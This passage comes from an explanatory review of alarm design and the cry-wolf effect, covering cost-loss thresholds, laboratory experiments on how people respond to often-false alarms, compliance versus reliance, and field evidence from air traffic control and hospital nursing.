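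A very low PPV can be acceptable if the loss is large enough. Swets and colleagues cite a detector of plastic explosives in luggage with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which would have produced an estimated 5 million false alarms for each bomb. By the cost-loss rule, searching the bags is better than ignoring the alarms if a bomb does more than 5 million times as much damage as a search costs. At $10 a search, that is $50 million, and destroying a full airliner would cost far more. But airports would have to search one bag in 20, and they may not have the staff.

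### When nobody can price the outcomes

Many organisations cannot or will not put a number on the harm done by false alarms and misses. Swets and colleagues ask how many safe people a hospital should detain to avoid discharging one who turns out to be violent, and note that no court has answered with a number. Experts who do give numbers may disagree widely. In a survey of medical directors of AIDS testing centres, 43% would advise a patient against pregnancy if the probability of infection was above 15%, while another 30% would require a probability of at least 95%.

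A common way around the problem is to fix the highest acceptable false alarm rate, then choose the threshold that gives the most hits without exceeding it. Analyse-it's *decision threshold*, a help page for statistical software, notes that simple screening tests often use a fixed rate of true or false positives. General Electric's patent *Method of setting a trigger point for an alarm* describes the same procedure for noisy measurements such as temperature: predict how likely false alarms are at various limits, specify the likelihood wanted and use the limit that produces it.

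A false alarm budget still implies a judgment of how bad a miss is, but nobody has to state it. In the worked example, a maximum false alarm rate of 1% is the best choice if C/L is 0.012, and a maximum of 0.1% is the best choice if C/L is 0.11. The implied judgment also changes with the base rate. If hazards became ten times rarer and the 1% budget stayed in place, the designer would in effect be treating each miss as ten times worse than before.

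Some designers fix the hit rate instead. *A State-Space Approach to Optimal Level-Crossing Prediction for Linear Gaussian Processes* (Martin, 2010) defines an optimal alarm system as the one with the fewest false alarms for a given probability of detection. This makes the best use of the detector, but it doesn't settle whether the last few hits are worth their false alarms. In the table, going from 933 hits to 990 adds about 183,000 false alarms, or about 3,200 for each extra hazard caught.

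A third kind of budget is the number of alarms that the staff can handle. Suppose they can handle 1,000 alarms per million cases, but the best threshold would produce 12,300. The threshold must then rise to about 3.24, where the detector catches 405 hazards and misses 595. A case just below this threshold has a 16% chance of being a hazard, so handling one more alarm would add a loss of 1 unit and prevent an expected loss of 16. The system may still look well tuned, because its PPV is 40%. The budget doesn't show how much another member of staff would be worth. It also makes the hit rate depend on the workload. If the number of cases doubled and the staff did not grow, the hit rate would fall from 41% to 30%.

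Designers can also leave the threshold to the user, who may know the consequences of errors better. Botzer and colleagues tested this with 72 engineering students, who set the threshold of an alarm for faulty products in a simulated factory. All knew the probability of a fault and the payoffs, but no group chose the best settings on average. Those who also saw the PPV and NPV came closest. In an earlier experiment that Botzer and colleagues describe, participants moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) attributes part of the difficulty to users' strong reaction to false alarms.

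### The assumption behind the rule

The cost-loss rule assumes that the threshold does not affect how people respond to an alarm. Roulston and Smith show that the best threshold is still C/L if people obey only a fixed share of warnings. In the worked example, an operator who ignored half of the alarms at random would cut the saving from 64,400 units to 32,200, but no other threshold would save more.

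The rule can fail if people's response to alarms depends on the threshold. A lower threshold brings more false alarms, and if those lead people to obey fewer true alarms, a threshold above C/L can do better.

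## How people respond to alarms that are often false

Laboratory experiments since the 1980s suggest that people answer alarms more slowly and less often when a smaller share of the alarms is true, so the choice of threshold affects how people respond. The size of the effect depends heavily on whether people can check an alarm before acting and on how much other work they have.

### Fear after a cancelled threat

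Researchers usually trace the cry-wolf effect to Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984). Breznitz called it the "false alarm effect", meaning that people are less afraid of a threat after an earlier one has come to nothing.

*Warning Fatigue* (Mackie, 2013), a thesis on Australian bushfire warnings, describes how Breznitz studied responses to a false alarm. Volunteers were told that they would receive an intense electric shock, which none of them had felt before, at a set time, and they watched a clock as they waited. Breznitz measured their fear by heart rate and skin conductivity, which rises as people sweat. The shock did not come, and Breznitz wanted to know how they would then react to another threat.

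When an experimenter threatened people with a shock, their fear rose. It fell when the threat was cancelled, and the next threat frightened them less. This drop in fear from one threat to the next was larger if the cancelled threat had seemed very probable, and if the new threat closely resembled the old one. Explaining afterwards why the shock had not come did not restore the credibility of the threats. The result on probability suggests that a false alarm damages credibility more when the warning presented the danger as nearly certain than when it gave modest odds.

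People who become less afraid of an alarm may still act on it. In some of the experiments, volunteers could protect themselves during three successive warnings, A, B and C, which lasted three minutes in total before the shock. Breznitz found that most of those who took protective action did so as soon as Warning A began, although they could have waited. A further experiment used instructions to control when people made this decision, to try to separate the effect on fear from the effect on protective behaviour. Later research on alarms has mostly measured whether and how fast people respond, rather than how afraid they are.

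### Other reasons for an unanswered alarm

People can leave alarms unanswered for reasons other than the cry-wolf effect. One is habituation, in which people stop noticing a sound that repeats often enough, as those who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. This happens even if every alarm is true. Another is overload. A nurse who gets more alarms than one person can attend to will leave some unanswered even if they are all true, and hospital staff often call the resulting exhaustion alarm fatigue. A person may also switch an alarm off, often because of false alarms, and will then miss later warnings, however credible they would have been.

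The cry-wolf effect depends on the share of alarms that are false. To isolate it, an experimenter has to vary that share without also increasing the number of alarms. Separating the effect from habituation and alarm volume matters in practice because a louder or more varied sound may overcome habituation, and extra staff may cope with the volume, but neither gives people a reason to believe the alarm. In a thesis survey of people in bushfire-prone parts of Australia, Mackie similarly treated over-warning and false alarms as separate components of "warning fatigue".

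### Slow answers and missing answers

Getty and colleagues measured how long people took to respond to occasional warnings while doing a tracking task that they had to keep accurate. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both good tracking and fast responses, and the experimenters varied the warnings' PPV. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick at PPVs of 0.39 and above, but most were slow at 0.25, the lowest PPV tested.

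In the middle-to-low PPV range, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow, so an average would have described neither. People seem to have either dealt with a warning at once or put it off, and to have put it off more often when the PPV was lower.

Other experiments counted how many alarms people answered. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding coordination task while alarms interrupted them. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and ranged in urgency from a green light with a mild sound to a red light with an insistent one taken from aircraft cockpits.

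About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. For example, a perfect matcher who knows that a quarter of the alarms are true answers a quarter of them. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-none strategy, answering either practically every alarm or practically none. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation that reports the same research, Bliss (1993) found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

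### One alarm at five base rates

Manzey and colleagues ran the most thorough test, with 256 students in four experiments. They used the chemical-plant alarm from the earlier examples and kept its hit rate and false alarm rate fixed. They varied only the share of faulty containers between groups, from 5% to 81%, which raised the PPV from 0.1 to 0.9. Any difference in behaviour between the groups therefore came from the base rate.

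In the first experiment, 56 students had five seconds to decide whether to let each container pass or click a button to send it for rework. They could not check whether the red light was correct. At the same time, they did mental arithmetic to order chemicals for the plant. They gained two points for each correct decision about a container, lost two for each wrong one, and gained 1.5 for each correct order. They received €7 plus a bonus of up to €8 that depended on their points.

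The students knew the alarm well. They practised on 100 containers with a buzzer that sounded after every wrong decision, then saw a table of the alarm's actual hits, misses and false alarms. They then worked through two blocks of 100 containers without the buzzer.

By the second block, students in the group with a PPV of 0.1 answered about 16% of the red lights on average. Those with PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9 answered almost all of them, and the rate jumped noticeably between 0.5 and 0.7. The table sorts the students by what they did in that block. (The split within the first three rows follows from the degrees of freedom in the paper's statistical tests.)

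| PPV | Students | Ignored 90% or more of alarms | Mixed | Answered 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored at least nine alarms in ten. Four of these students were in the group where exactly half were true.

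The group averages resemble probability matching, but individual students behaved very differently from one another. At a PPV of 0.1, a matcher would answer 10% of alarms, which is close to the average of 16%. But seven of the twelve students answered almost none, and one student who answered practically every alarm accounts for about half of the average. The students with a mixed strategy answered more alarms than exact matching would predict: 20% at a PPV of 0.1, 47% at 0.3, 66% at 0.5 and 84% at 0.7. The difference was statistically significant at every PPV except 0.3, where the comparison involved five people.

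All-or-none strategies were also much more common among Manzey's students than in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues. In the three groups with PPVs from 0.3 to 0.7, about the same range as in Bliss's experiment, 17 of 34 students used one, compared with about a tenth of Bliss's students. Manzey's students knew the exact figures and payoffs, which may have encouraged them to pick one policy and stick to it. They also had no way to check the alarms, which may matter too. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2003 review in which Bliss compared several of his own experiments and found that all-or-none responding reached 52% where people could not check the alarms and never exceeded 12% where they could.

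The students at low PPVs ignored the most alarms even though they had the fewest to deal with, so neither habituation nor the volume of alarms can explain why they ignored so many. The red light came on for about 42 containers in every 100 when 5% of the containers were faulty, and for about 72 in every 100 when 81% were faulty.

The three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less also completed more chemical orders than the other two, because ignoring an alarm took no time. False alarms had no visible effect on how much the students trusted the green light.

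### What changes when people can check

In the second experiment, 80 new students could check a heat image of a container before deciding. The image was always accurate. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on the orders.

Manzey and colleagues expected people to check alarms most often at a PPV of 0.5, where the red light leaves the most doubt, and rarely at both extremes. At a PPV of 0.1 or 0.9, a person who assumes the likelier answer is right nine times out of ten. The prediction held for the upper half of the range, and at 0.9 the students most often sent the container for rework without checking it. But at 0.1 and 0.3 they still checked nearly every alarm, even though they usually found nothing wrong.

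By the second block, students had almost stopped ignoring alarms. Of the 32 students in the two groups with the lowest positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are true), only two ignored more than half of the alarms in that block, and none ignored 90%. Students made the best decisions when the alarms were least trustworthy. They decided correctly on 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, but only 82% at 0.7, because at 0.7 they more often obeyed without checking.

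The checks took time from the other task. In the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, students completed about 61 orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking". A calculation using the experiment's points shows that whether it was a mistake depends on the PPV. At 0.1, someone who ignored every alarm would be right 90% of the time. Being right 98% of the time instead means three or four more correct decisions per block. Each adds four points (a gain of two in place of a loss of two), for a total of about 13, while the 14 lost orders were worth about 21 points. At 0.3, there would be nearly 12 more correct decisions, worth about 47 points. So checking probably lowered the students' scores a little at 0.1 and raised them substantially at 0.3. The calculation is approximate because it compares different people and uses an average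 number of orders for all three groups.

In the third experiment, 60 students had a harder check to do: they had to inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. Every group checked somewhat less often, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms.

Adding a third task had a larger effect. The fourth experiment returned to the eight-second check but also had another 60 students exchange coolant in the plant by opening and closing valves in the right order. At a PPV of 0.1, students ignored most of the alarms. Three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%, compared with none of 16 under the lighter workload and seven of 12 when checking was impossible. At 0.7, students mostly obeyed the alarms without checking. Checking remained the main response only at 0.3 and 0.5. Manzey and colleagues note that Bliss and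 Dunn had already found in 2000 that a heavier workload strengthens the cry-wolf effect.

In all three experiments with checks, people checked more when the likely mistake was to ignore a true alarm than when it was to obey a false one, although both mistakes carried the same points penalty. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students, who played the operators of a chemical plant, felt that a miss was worse. They also suggest that people may forgive themselves more easily for an error made in following a machine's advice than for one made in disregarding it. The number of alarms may also have contributed, since a student who checked every red light would have made about 42 checks per block at a PPV of 0.1, but 72 at 0.9.

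### Is ignoring an alarm a mistake?

For most of the students who did it, ignoring the alarms was the best available policy. Under the cost-loss rule, someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones should answer all of them if the PPV is above C/L and none if it is below. Answering only a share r of them has an expected cost per alarm of

r × C + (1 − r) × PPV × L

This cost is a straight line in r, so it is always lowest at one of the two extremes, and no mixture of them can lower it further.

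In the first experiment, a wrong decision lost the same number of points in either direction, so C/L was 0.5. Students with PPVs of 0.1 or 0.3 therefore maximised their points by ignoring every alarm, even before counting the extra orders they could complete. At a PPV of 0.5, their choice made no difference to their score on the containers. Getty and colleagues similarly judged their own participants' strategies "essentially optimal" for the experiment's costs and benefits. A slow response can be the right one if the warning is probably false and the other task is well rewarded.

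Probability matching is harder to defend. If 25% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random 25% of them makes the right decision 62.5% of the time on average, while someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. Alarms picked at random are no more likely to be true than the ones left unanswered. Matching would make sense for a person who had some other clue about which alarms were true, but the containers offered none. Manzey and colleagues think it most likely that these students were reluctant to disregard an alarm altogether and settled on a compromise.

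Ignoring alarms that are often false becomes the worse choice when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. The table shows the total loss from 100 alarms, of which 10 are true (a PPV of 0.1). Each answered alarm adds 1 unit of loss, and each unanswered true alarm adds either 2 units or 20.

| Policy | Loss of 2 (C/L = 0.5) | Loss of 20 (C/L = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 100 | 100 |
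| Answer 10 at random (matching) | 28 | 190 |
| Ignore all | 20 | 200 |

With the larger loss, a person who ignores the alarms does twice as badly as one who answers them all, and the matcher does almost as badly. Most alarms for serious hazards resemble the case in the right-hand column. In these cases the cry-wolf effect is an error, at least from the point of view of whoever bears the loss.

A worker whose pay depends on output bears the cost of every interruption, while the loss from an accident may fall mainly on other people. The worker's own C/L can then be well above the organisation's, so ignoring alarms can be sensible for the worker but disastrous for the organisation. Manzey and colleagues accept that the cry-wolf effect can be rational for the operator without being safe. For high-risk workplaces where operators cannot check an alarm, they recommend a binding rule to respond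 to every alarm, whatever its PPV. Airline pilots already work under such a rule for warnings of an imminent collision with another aircraft.

A sharp loss of confidence after a single false alarm, as in Breznitz's experiments, can be reasonable too if people do not yet know how good the alarm is. Someone who thinks a new alarm is equally likely to be excellent (95% of its warnings are true) or poor (20% are true) expects 57.5% of warnings to be true. A warning from the poor alarm is 16 times as likely to be false as one from the excellent alarm, so after one false alarm, Bayes' rule lowers the expectation to about 24%. This reasoning also fits the finding that people lost more fear when the new threat resembled the cancelled one, since a false alarm is better evidence about similar warnings than about different ones. For people who already know the PPV, as Manzey's students did, one more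 false alarm adds almost no information and should not change their confidence.

### What students in a laboratory cannot show

The hazards in these experiments were frequent. Even in Manzey and colleagues' lowest group, one container in 20 was faulty and one alarm in ten was true, so a student met about four true alarms in a 13-minute block. In the West African air traffic records, only two of 315 conflict alerts were genuine, and the collision warnings in the American field test would have had a PPV of about 1 in 12,000. No group in the experiments faced conditions close to these, and a student who checks 42 alarms to find four real faults may not keep checking for years without finding any.

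The stakes were small and mostly symmetrical. A bad container hurt no one, and the bonus was at most €15. Manzey and colleagues warn that the equal penalties may have exaggerated how readily people ignore alarms at moderate PPVs, since misses usually matter much more in real workplaces. They expect the opposite bias at high PPVs, because responding took only a couple of clicks, whereas stopping a process or evacuating a building is far more work. Real operators might therefore obey these alarms less often than the students did. The checks were also unrealistic because they always removed all doubt.

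The students also heard no buzzer after the practice block, so those who ignored a true alarm did not find out at once and had no chance to learn from the mistake. A worker who has seen an ignored alarm end in an accident may be more willing to answer many false ones than a worker who has never seen a true alarm.

The samples are too small to establish the size of the effect. Seven of 12 students (58%) ignored nearly all alarms, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 85%. The students had volunteered for a short session and had none of the training, supervision or legal duties of a controller or a nurse. Breznitz's shocks were more frightening than lost points, but according to Mackie, Breznitz did not extend the book's results to natural hazards because he thought the effect "too complicated a phenomenon to be studied in its natural environment".

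## What false alarms and misses each do to an operator's behaviour

People respond to an alarm's silence as well as to its sound. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, proposed treating these responses as two dimensions of trust, after an experiment in which students sorted items in a simulated factory with the help of a warning light. Compliance means taking the required action when an alarm sounds, as when someone leaves the building at every fire alarm. Reliance means taking no precautions while the alarm is silent, as when someone leaves a pan on the stove because the smoke detector would give a warning.

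Meyer developed the distinction further in 2004, and other researchers used it to predict that false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses only reliance. This would also be a sensible response, because it makes sense to judge an alarm that sounds by how often its warnings are true (the PPV) and a silent one by how often its silence is right (the NPV).

If the prediction holds, moving the threshold reduces one kind of damage but increases the other. For the laboratory alarm and 1,000 containers, of which 100 are faulty, lowering the threshold from 1.09 to −0.50 cuts the misses from 50 to about 6 and raises the NPV from 94% to 98%, so the operator has more reason to trust a green light. It also raises the false alarms from 123 to 622 and lowers the PPV from 29% to 13%, which gives the operator less reason to believe a red light.

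Low compliance delays the operator's response to alarms, while low reliance harms the operator's other work, because the operator keeps checking the gauges that the alarm is supposed to monitor. If these two kinds of damage were separate, a designer could choose between them. If false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, a low threshold does more harm than the prediction implies.

### Evidence for separate effects

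Eye movements show both responses most directly. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the gaze of 39 student pilots flying a simulated drone. The pilots steered to targets, searched a camera picture for camouflaged objects and watched gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and a fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect more often.

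| Alarm | Share of time looking at the camera picture | Share of time looking at the gauges | Delay before looking at the gauges, when busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 13% | 19 s after a failure |
| Perfect | 59% | 6% | 4.5 s after an alarm |
| Mostly false alarms | 56% | 11% | 16 s after an alarm |
| Mostly misses | 46% | 19% | 4 s after an alarm |

Pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures looked at the gauges as promptly after an alarm as pilots with a perfect one. But they spent three times as much of their time watching the gauges during quiet periods, which left less time for the camera picture. Pilots with frequent false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, then examined them for about seven seconds longer than the perfect-alarm group before responding.

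The group with mostly false alarms watched the gauges almost twice as much as the group with a perfect alarm, which fits the prediction less well. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made these pilots suspicious of the whole system. However, their alarm also missed one failure, so some extra watching was reasonable.

The eye-tracking study followed experiments that Dixon and Wickens published in 2006, which used a similar drone simulation. There, too, pilots did worse on their other tasks when the alarm missed more failures, and they responded less well to system failures when it gave more false alarms.

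Chancey's 2016 Old Dominion University dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, found a clearer separation between the effects of false alarms and misses in a larger sample. In the study, 88 people flew a simulated aircraft and also responded to an alarm system. Each person used one system that was 90% reliable and one that was 60% reliable. The errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for the others. Reliability affected compliance only in the false-alarm group and reliance only in the miss group.

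### Evidence that false alarms harm both

Each pilot in the drone experiments encountered only two or three errors of the main kind, too few to show whether false alarms also reduced reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley designed a more sensitive test, reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) and published in a journal the following year. They asked 32 students to keep a cursor on a drifting target with a joystick and to press a key whenever a gauge left its permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the range changed every 30 seconds.

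After some practice, each student completed 80 trials, half of which contained a failure. One group had no alarm and one had a perfect alarm. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alarms were right in 60% of the trials, and the students knew which error to expect.

Misses had the predicted effect. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm took 1.69 seconds.

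But false alarms also worsened performance on the joystick task while the alarm was silent. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only in the opening seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. The false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 98 for the group with a perfect alarm and 131 for the group with none. It was also higher than the miss-prone group's 182, although that difference could be due to chance.

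Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The false-alarm-prone system sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and the miss-prone one in only 8, so the number of interruptions may have disrupted tracking. People notice a false alarm at once but may notice a miss late or never, so false alarms may do more to convince them that the whole system is bad. Finally, the students may have looked at the gauge in advance so that they were ready to judge the next alarm.

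This last explanation seems plausible, although the researchers doubted it because the students were slow to respond when the alarm came. An alarm sounded in nine trials out of ten and was true only 56% of the time, so the students could expect to have to check the gauge within seconds. Reading the new range early would have made sense even if the check remained slow. In that case, the students would have tracked poorly because they were preparing for the next alarm, not because they did not trust the alarm's silence.

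Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested whether the difference depends on how noticeable the errors are. They had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose false alarms and misses were equally noticeable. Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts. As predicted, compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone aid. This suggests that part of the earlier result came from false alarms being easier to notice. People can rely on a false-alarm-prone aid more than on a miss-prone one but still less than on a perfect one.

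Meyer's own later work supports only half of the prediction. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) varied the PPV and the NPV of an alarm and measured how much evidence people required before acting, how fast they responded and how confident they felt. In the first two measures, the NPV had no effect on compliance, but the PPV affected reliance. In the confidence ratings, the PPV did not affect reliance. Meyer and colleagues conclude that compliance and reliance are "separate, but related, forms of trust".

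Chancey reached a similar view of trust, even though false alarms and misses had clearly separate effects on behaviour. A statistical analysis of participants' trust ratings suggested that false alarms affected both compliance and reliance by lowering trust, but only when the risk was high. Misses did not affect reliance through trust, and people may watch the gauges after a miss simply because the gauges need watching.

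These studies all found that misses leave compliance largely intact, but they differ on whether false alarms reduce reliance. The answer seems to depend on how many false alarms there are and how noticeable they are.

### Which error is worse

Dixon and colleagues concluded that designers should worry more about false alarms than misses, because false alarms damage two responses and misses only one. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds for those with the miss-prone system. The false-alarm group was also worse at distinguishing failures from normal readings, with a d' of 2.04 against 2.61. On both measures, it did worse than students with no alarm.

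Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found the opposite in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box, as a stand-in for flying. They also watched a traffic display for conflicts, meaning aircraft that would pass within three nautical miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, 80 in each session of about 14 minutes. Twelve pilots used an alarm that gave ten false alarms and missed ten conflicts. In a second experiment, twelve others used an alarm with a lower threshold, which gave 16 false alarms and missed four.

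Pilots performed better on both tasks in the experiment with the lower threshold. Their d' for conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first experiment, and their tracking error was 11% lower. Compliance was little worse, as average response times did not differ significantly between the experiments, although pilots were slower with the lower threshold in some conditions, such as when the joystick task was easy.

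Wickens and Colcombe call their first alarm "miss-prone", but its errors were evenly balanced. The table compares the four alarms, with errors per 80 cases. (The errors for the pilots' alarms are those of a simple on-off version. The pilots also used a three-level version, and their d' averages over both.)

| Alarm | False alarms | Misses | PPV | NPV | Users' d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, false-alarm-prone | 32 | 0 | 56% | 100% | 2.04 |
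| Dixon and colleagues, miss-prone | 0 | 32 | 100% | 56% | 2.61 |
| Wickens and Colcombe, lower threshold | 16 | 4 | 72% | 82% | 3.38 |
| Wickens and Colcombe, balanced | 10 | 10 | 78% | 71% | 1.89 |

All four alarms discriminated about equally well on their own, with a d' of roughly 1.3 to 1.5, but their thresholds were very different. (For the two alarms that made no errors of one kind, the d' uses the common correction of counting zero errors as half an error.) Wickens and Colcombe moved their threshold by about half a standard deviation from a nearly central position. The two thresholds in the other study were at opposite extremes, about three standard deviations apart. The results are therefore compatible, since a modest shift towards false alarms may help even if an extreme one does more harm than an equally extreme shift towards misses.

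The tasks also differed. A traffic conflict became clearer as the aircraft approached, so a pilot could make a better decision by hesitating, but a student gained nothing by hesitating over the gauge. Wickens and Colcombe think this explains part of the improvement in their second experiment but admit that most of it remains unexplained. Some of it may reflect differences between the two groups of pilots.

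Whether false alarms or misses are worse also depends on which task matters more. In the eye-tracking study, busy pilots caught 42% of system failures when their alarm gave mostly false alarms, compared with 58% when it mostly missed failures. In quieter periods, the false-alarm group found 75% of the camouflaged objects and the miss group found 61%, though the differences in this search task were not statistically reliable. An operator whose main job is the search might prefer the false alarms.

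These findings may not hold for rare hazards. In the gauge and traffic experiments, about half the cases were hazards, so people met misses often enough to learn from them. In the earlier worked example, with one hazard in 1,000 cases, raising the threshold from 2.27 to 3.39 increases the PPV from 6% to 50% but lowers the NPV only from 99.98% to 99.93%. Operators would hardly notice the change in the NPV, so a low threshold would probably gain little reliance in exchange for the lost compliance. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to alarms with a PPV well below 50%, where the cry-wolf effect may be much larger.

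### When an alarm is worse than none

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon made the best-known estimate of how accurate an alarm must be to help its user. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, describes their method. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people with an imperfect alarm and people without one. They scored each comparison by whether the alarm had significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a line relating the scores to the alarm's reliability, which is the share of all cases, hazardous or harmless, that it classifies correctly. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

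Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter selection of studies and with effect sizes instead of the simple scores. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated a crossover at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies, the 2006 drone experiments and the gauge experiment with 32 students, found that an alarm made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and when Rein and colleagues excluded them, they found no crossover.

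The same analysis found no reliable relationship between an alarm's PPV and its benefit. This is only weak evidence that PPV doesn't matter, because the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and workload. Experiments that change only the PPV find large effects on how people respond.

A cutoff based on reliability is also of little use when hazards are rare, because correct rejections then far outnumber all other outcomes, and even an alarm that never sounded would pass. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the cutoff to Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. In tests with Washington air traffic, its best reliability was 96%, far above the cutoff, if they counted every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. If they left out the correct rejections,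 it was 19%, far below the cutoff.

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ adaptation to imperfect automation*, tested the 70% cutoff directly with alarms that missed failures but never sounded falsely. They divided 65 students into five groups, who steered a cursor, managed fuel tanks and watched engine gauges for half an hour. One group had no alarm. The others had alarms that caught 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of the engine failures. (These figures are hit rates, so they are not strictly comparable with the 70%.)

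Even the alarm with the lowest hit rate helped. Students and this alarm together detected 91% of the failures, while students without an alarm detected 73%. The students with this alarm also did no worse on the other tasks than the unaided students. But it saved them no effort, since they came to watch the gauges as much as the unaided students did. Their steering also deteriorated over the half hour, while every other group's improved. Onnasch and colleagues warn that people may be unable to keep up this extra effort over longer periods.

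The detection figures also show that the students relied more on better alarms. Assuming they detected every failure that set off the alarm, they caught about 70% of the failures that the two worst alarms missed, 46% of those that the 87.5% alarm missed and 33% of those that the best alarm missed. The last figure is rough because the best alarm missed just three failures per student. Students and the best alarm together still detected 96% of failures.

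## Evidence from working alarm systems and public warnings

Field studies can show whether false alarms still weaken people's responses when the stakes are high. An air traffic controller who ignores a conflict alert may let two airliners collide, whereas a student who ignores a red light in a laboratory only loses two points. However, field studies do not randomly assign controllers, nurses or towns to good and bad alarms, so other differences between them can look like a cry-wolf effect or hide a real one.

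### Air traffic controllers

Some accounts of aircraft collisions partly blame controllers who had learned to disregard alerts. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in radar records of 495 conflict alerts. About 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%. If the laboratory results carried over, control centres with more false alerts should have missed more true ones or responded to them later, but the researchers found no evidence of either.

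Centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered in total, but only unanswered true alerts count as evidence of a cry-wolf effect. If controllers everywhere answered every true alert and no false ones, a centre where 28% of alerts were false would leave 28% unanswered, and a centre where 58% were false would leave 58% unanswered. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), the team's conference paper on a nearly identical sample from five centres, also found no link between false alerts and actual losses of separation.

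Controllers watch the same traffic as the software, and they often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. A false alert does little harm when the controller already knows the situation. However, when a conflict was hard to picture from the two flight paths, controllers relied on the alert more but complied with it less, so they responded worst when the alert was most useful. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alerting software needed no substantial change, except perhaps for these conflicts.

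This is the strongest evidence against a cry-wolf effect among professionals, but it comes from centres where between 42% and 72% of the alerts were true. Those conditions were mild, since laboratory participants who could check an alarm seldom ignored it even when a far smaller share of alarms were true, unless they were very busy. A comparison of only five centres could also have missed a modest effect. The result may not hold in the West African airspace where 0.6% of alerts were true.

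### Hospital nurses

Nurses work with much less reliable alarms. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) covered 24 observational studies of bedside monitors and found that from less than 1% to 36% of alarms were "actionable", meaning they warranted special attention or treatment. The rest were false alarms or nuisance alarms.

The review describes a 2015 study by Bonafide and colleagues, who used video to time nurses' responses on a children's ward and in a children's intensive care unit. The monitors sounded 5,070 times in 210 patient-hours, or about 24 times an hour for each patient. Only 13% of the alarms in intensive care and 1% of those on the ward were actionable. Nurses took longer to respond when more non-actionable alarms had sounded in the previous two hours.

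This finding fits the cry-wolf effect, but it fits overload equally well. When at least 87% of alarms are non-actionable, a nurse who has heard many non-actionable alarms has also heard many alarms overall, and has probably been busy for those two hours.

Voepel-Lewis and colleagues separated the effect of overload from the cry-wolf effect in a 2013 study of an adult ward. According to the review, nurses took about 58 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, and 42 to 45 seconds for the others. Exposure to false alarms had no detectable effect on response time, which suggests that overload explains the delay. A 2003 study of a cardiac unit by Billinghurst and colleagues supports the cry-wolf effect instead, because nurses with a smaller share of valid alarms responded more slowly. But those nurses also had sicker patients, who may have kept them busier.

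Some hospital alarms have a PPV well below anything tested in the laboratory. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* describes a study based on 551 hours of video, in which 38 nurses cared for 100 children. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, a PPV of 0.4%, and the average response took 10.4 minutes. That average almost entirely reflects alarms that needed no action, so it could be just as long even if nurses had responded to all 50 actionable alarms within seconds.

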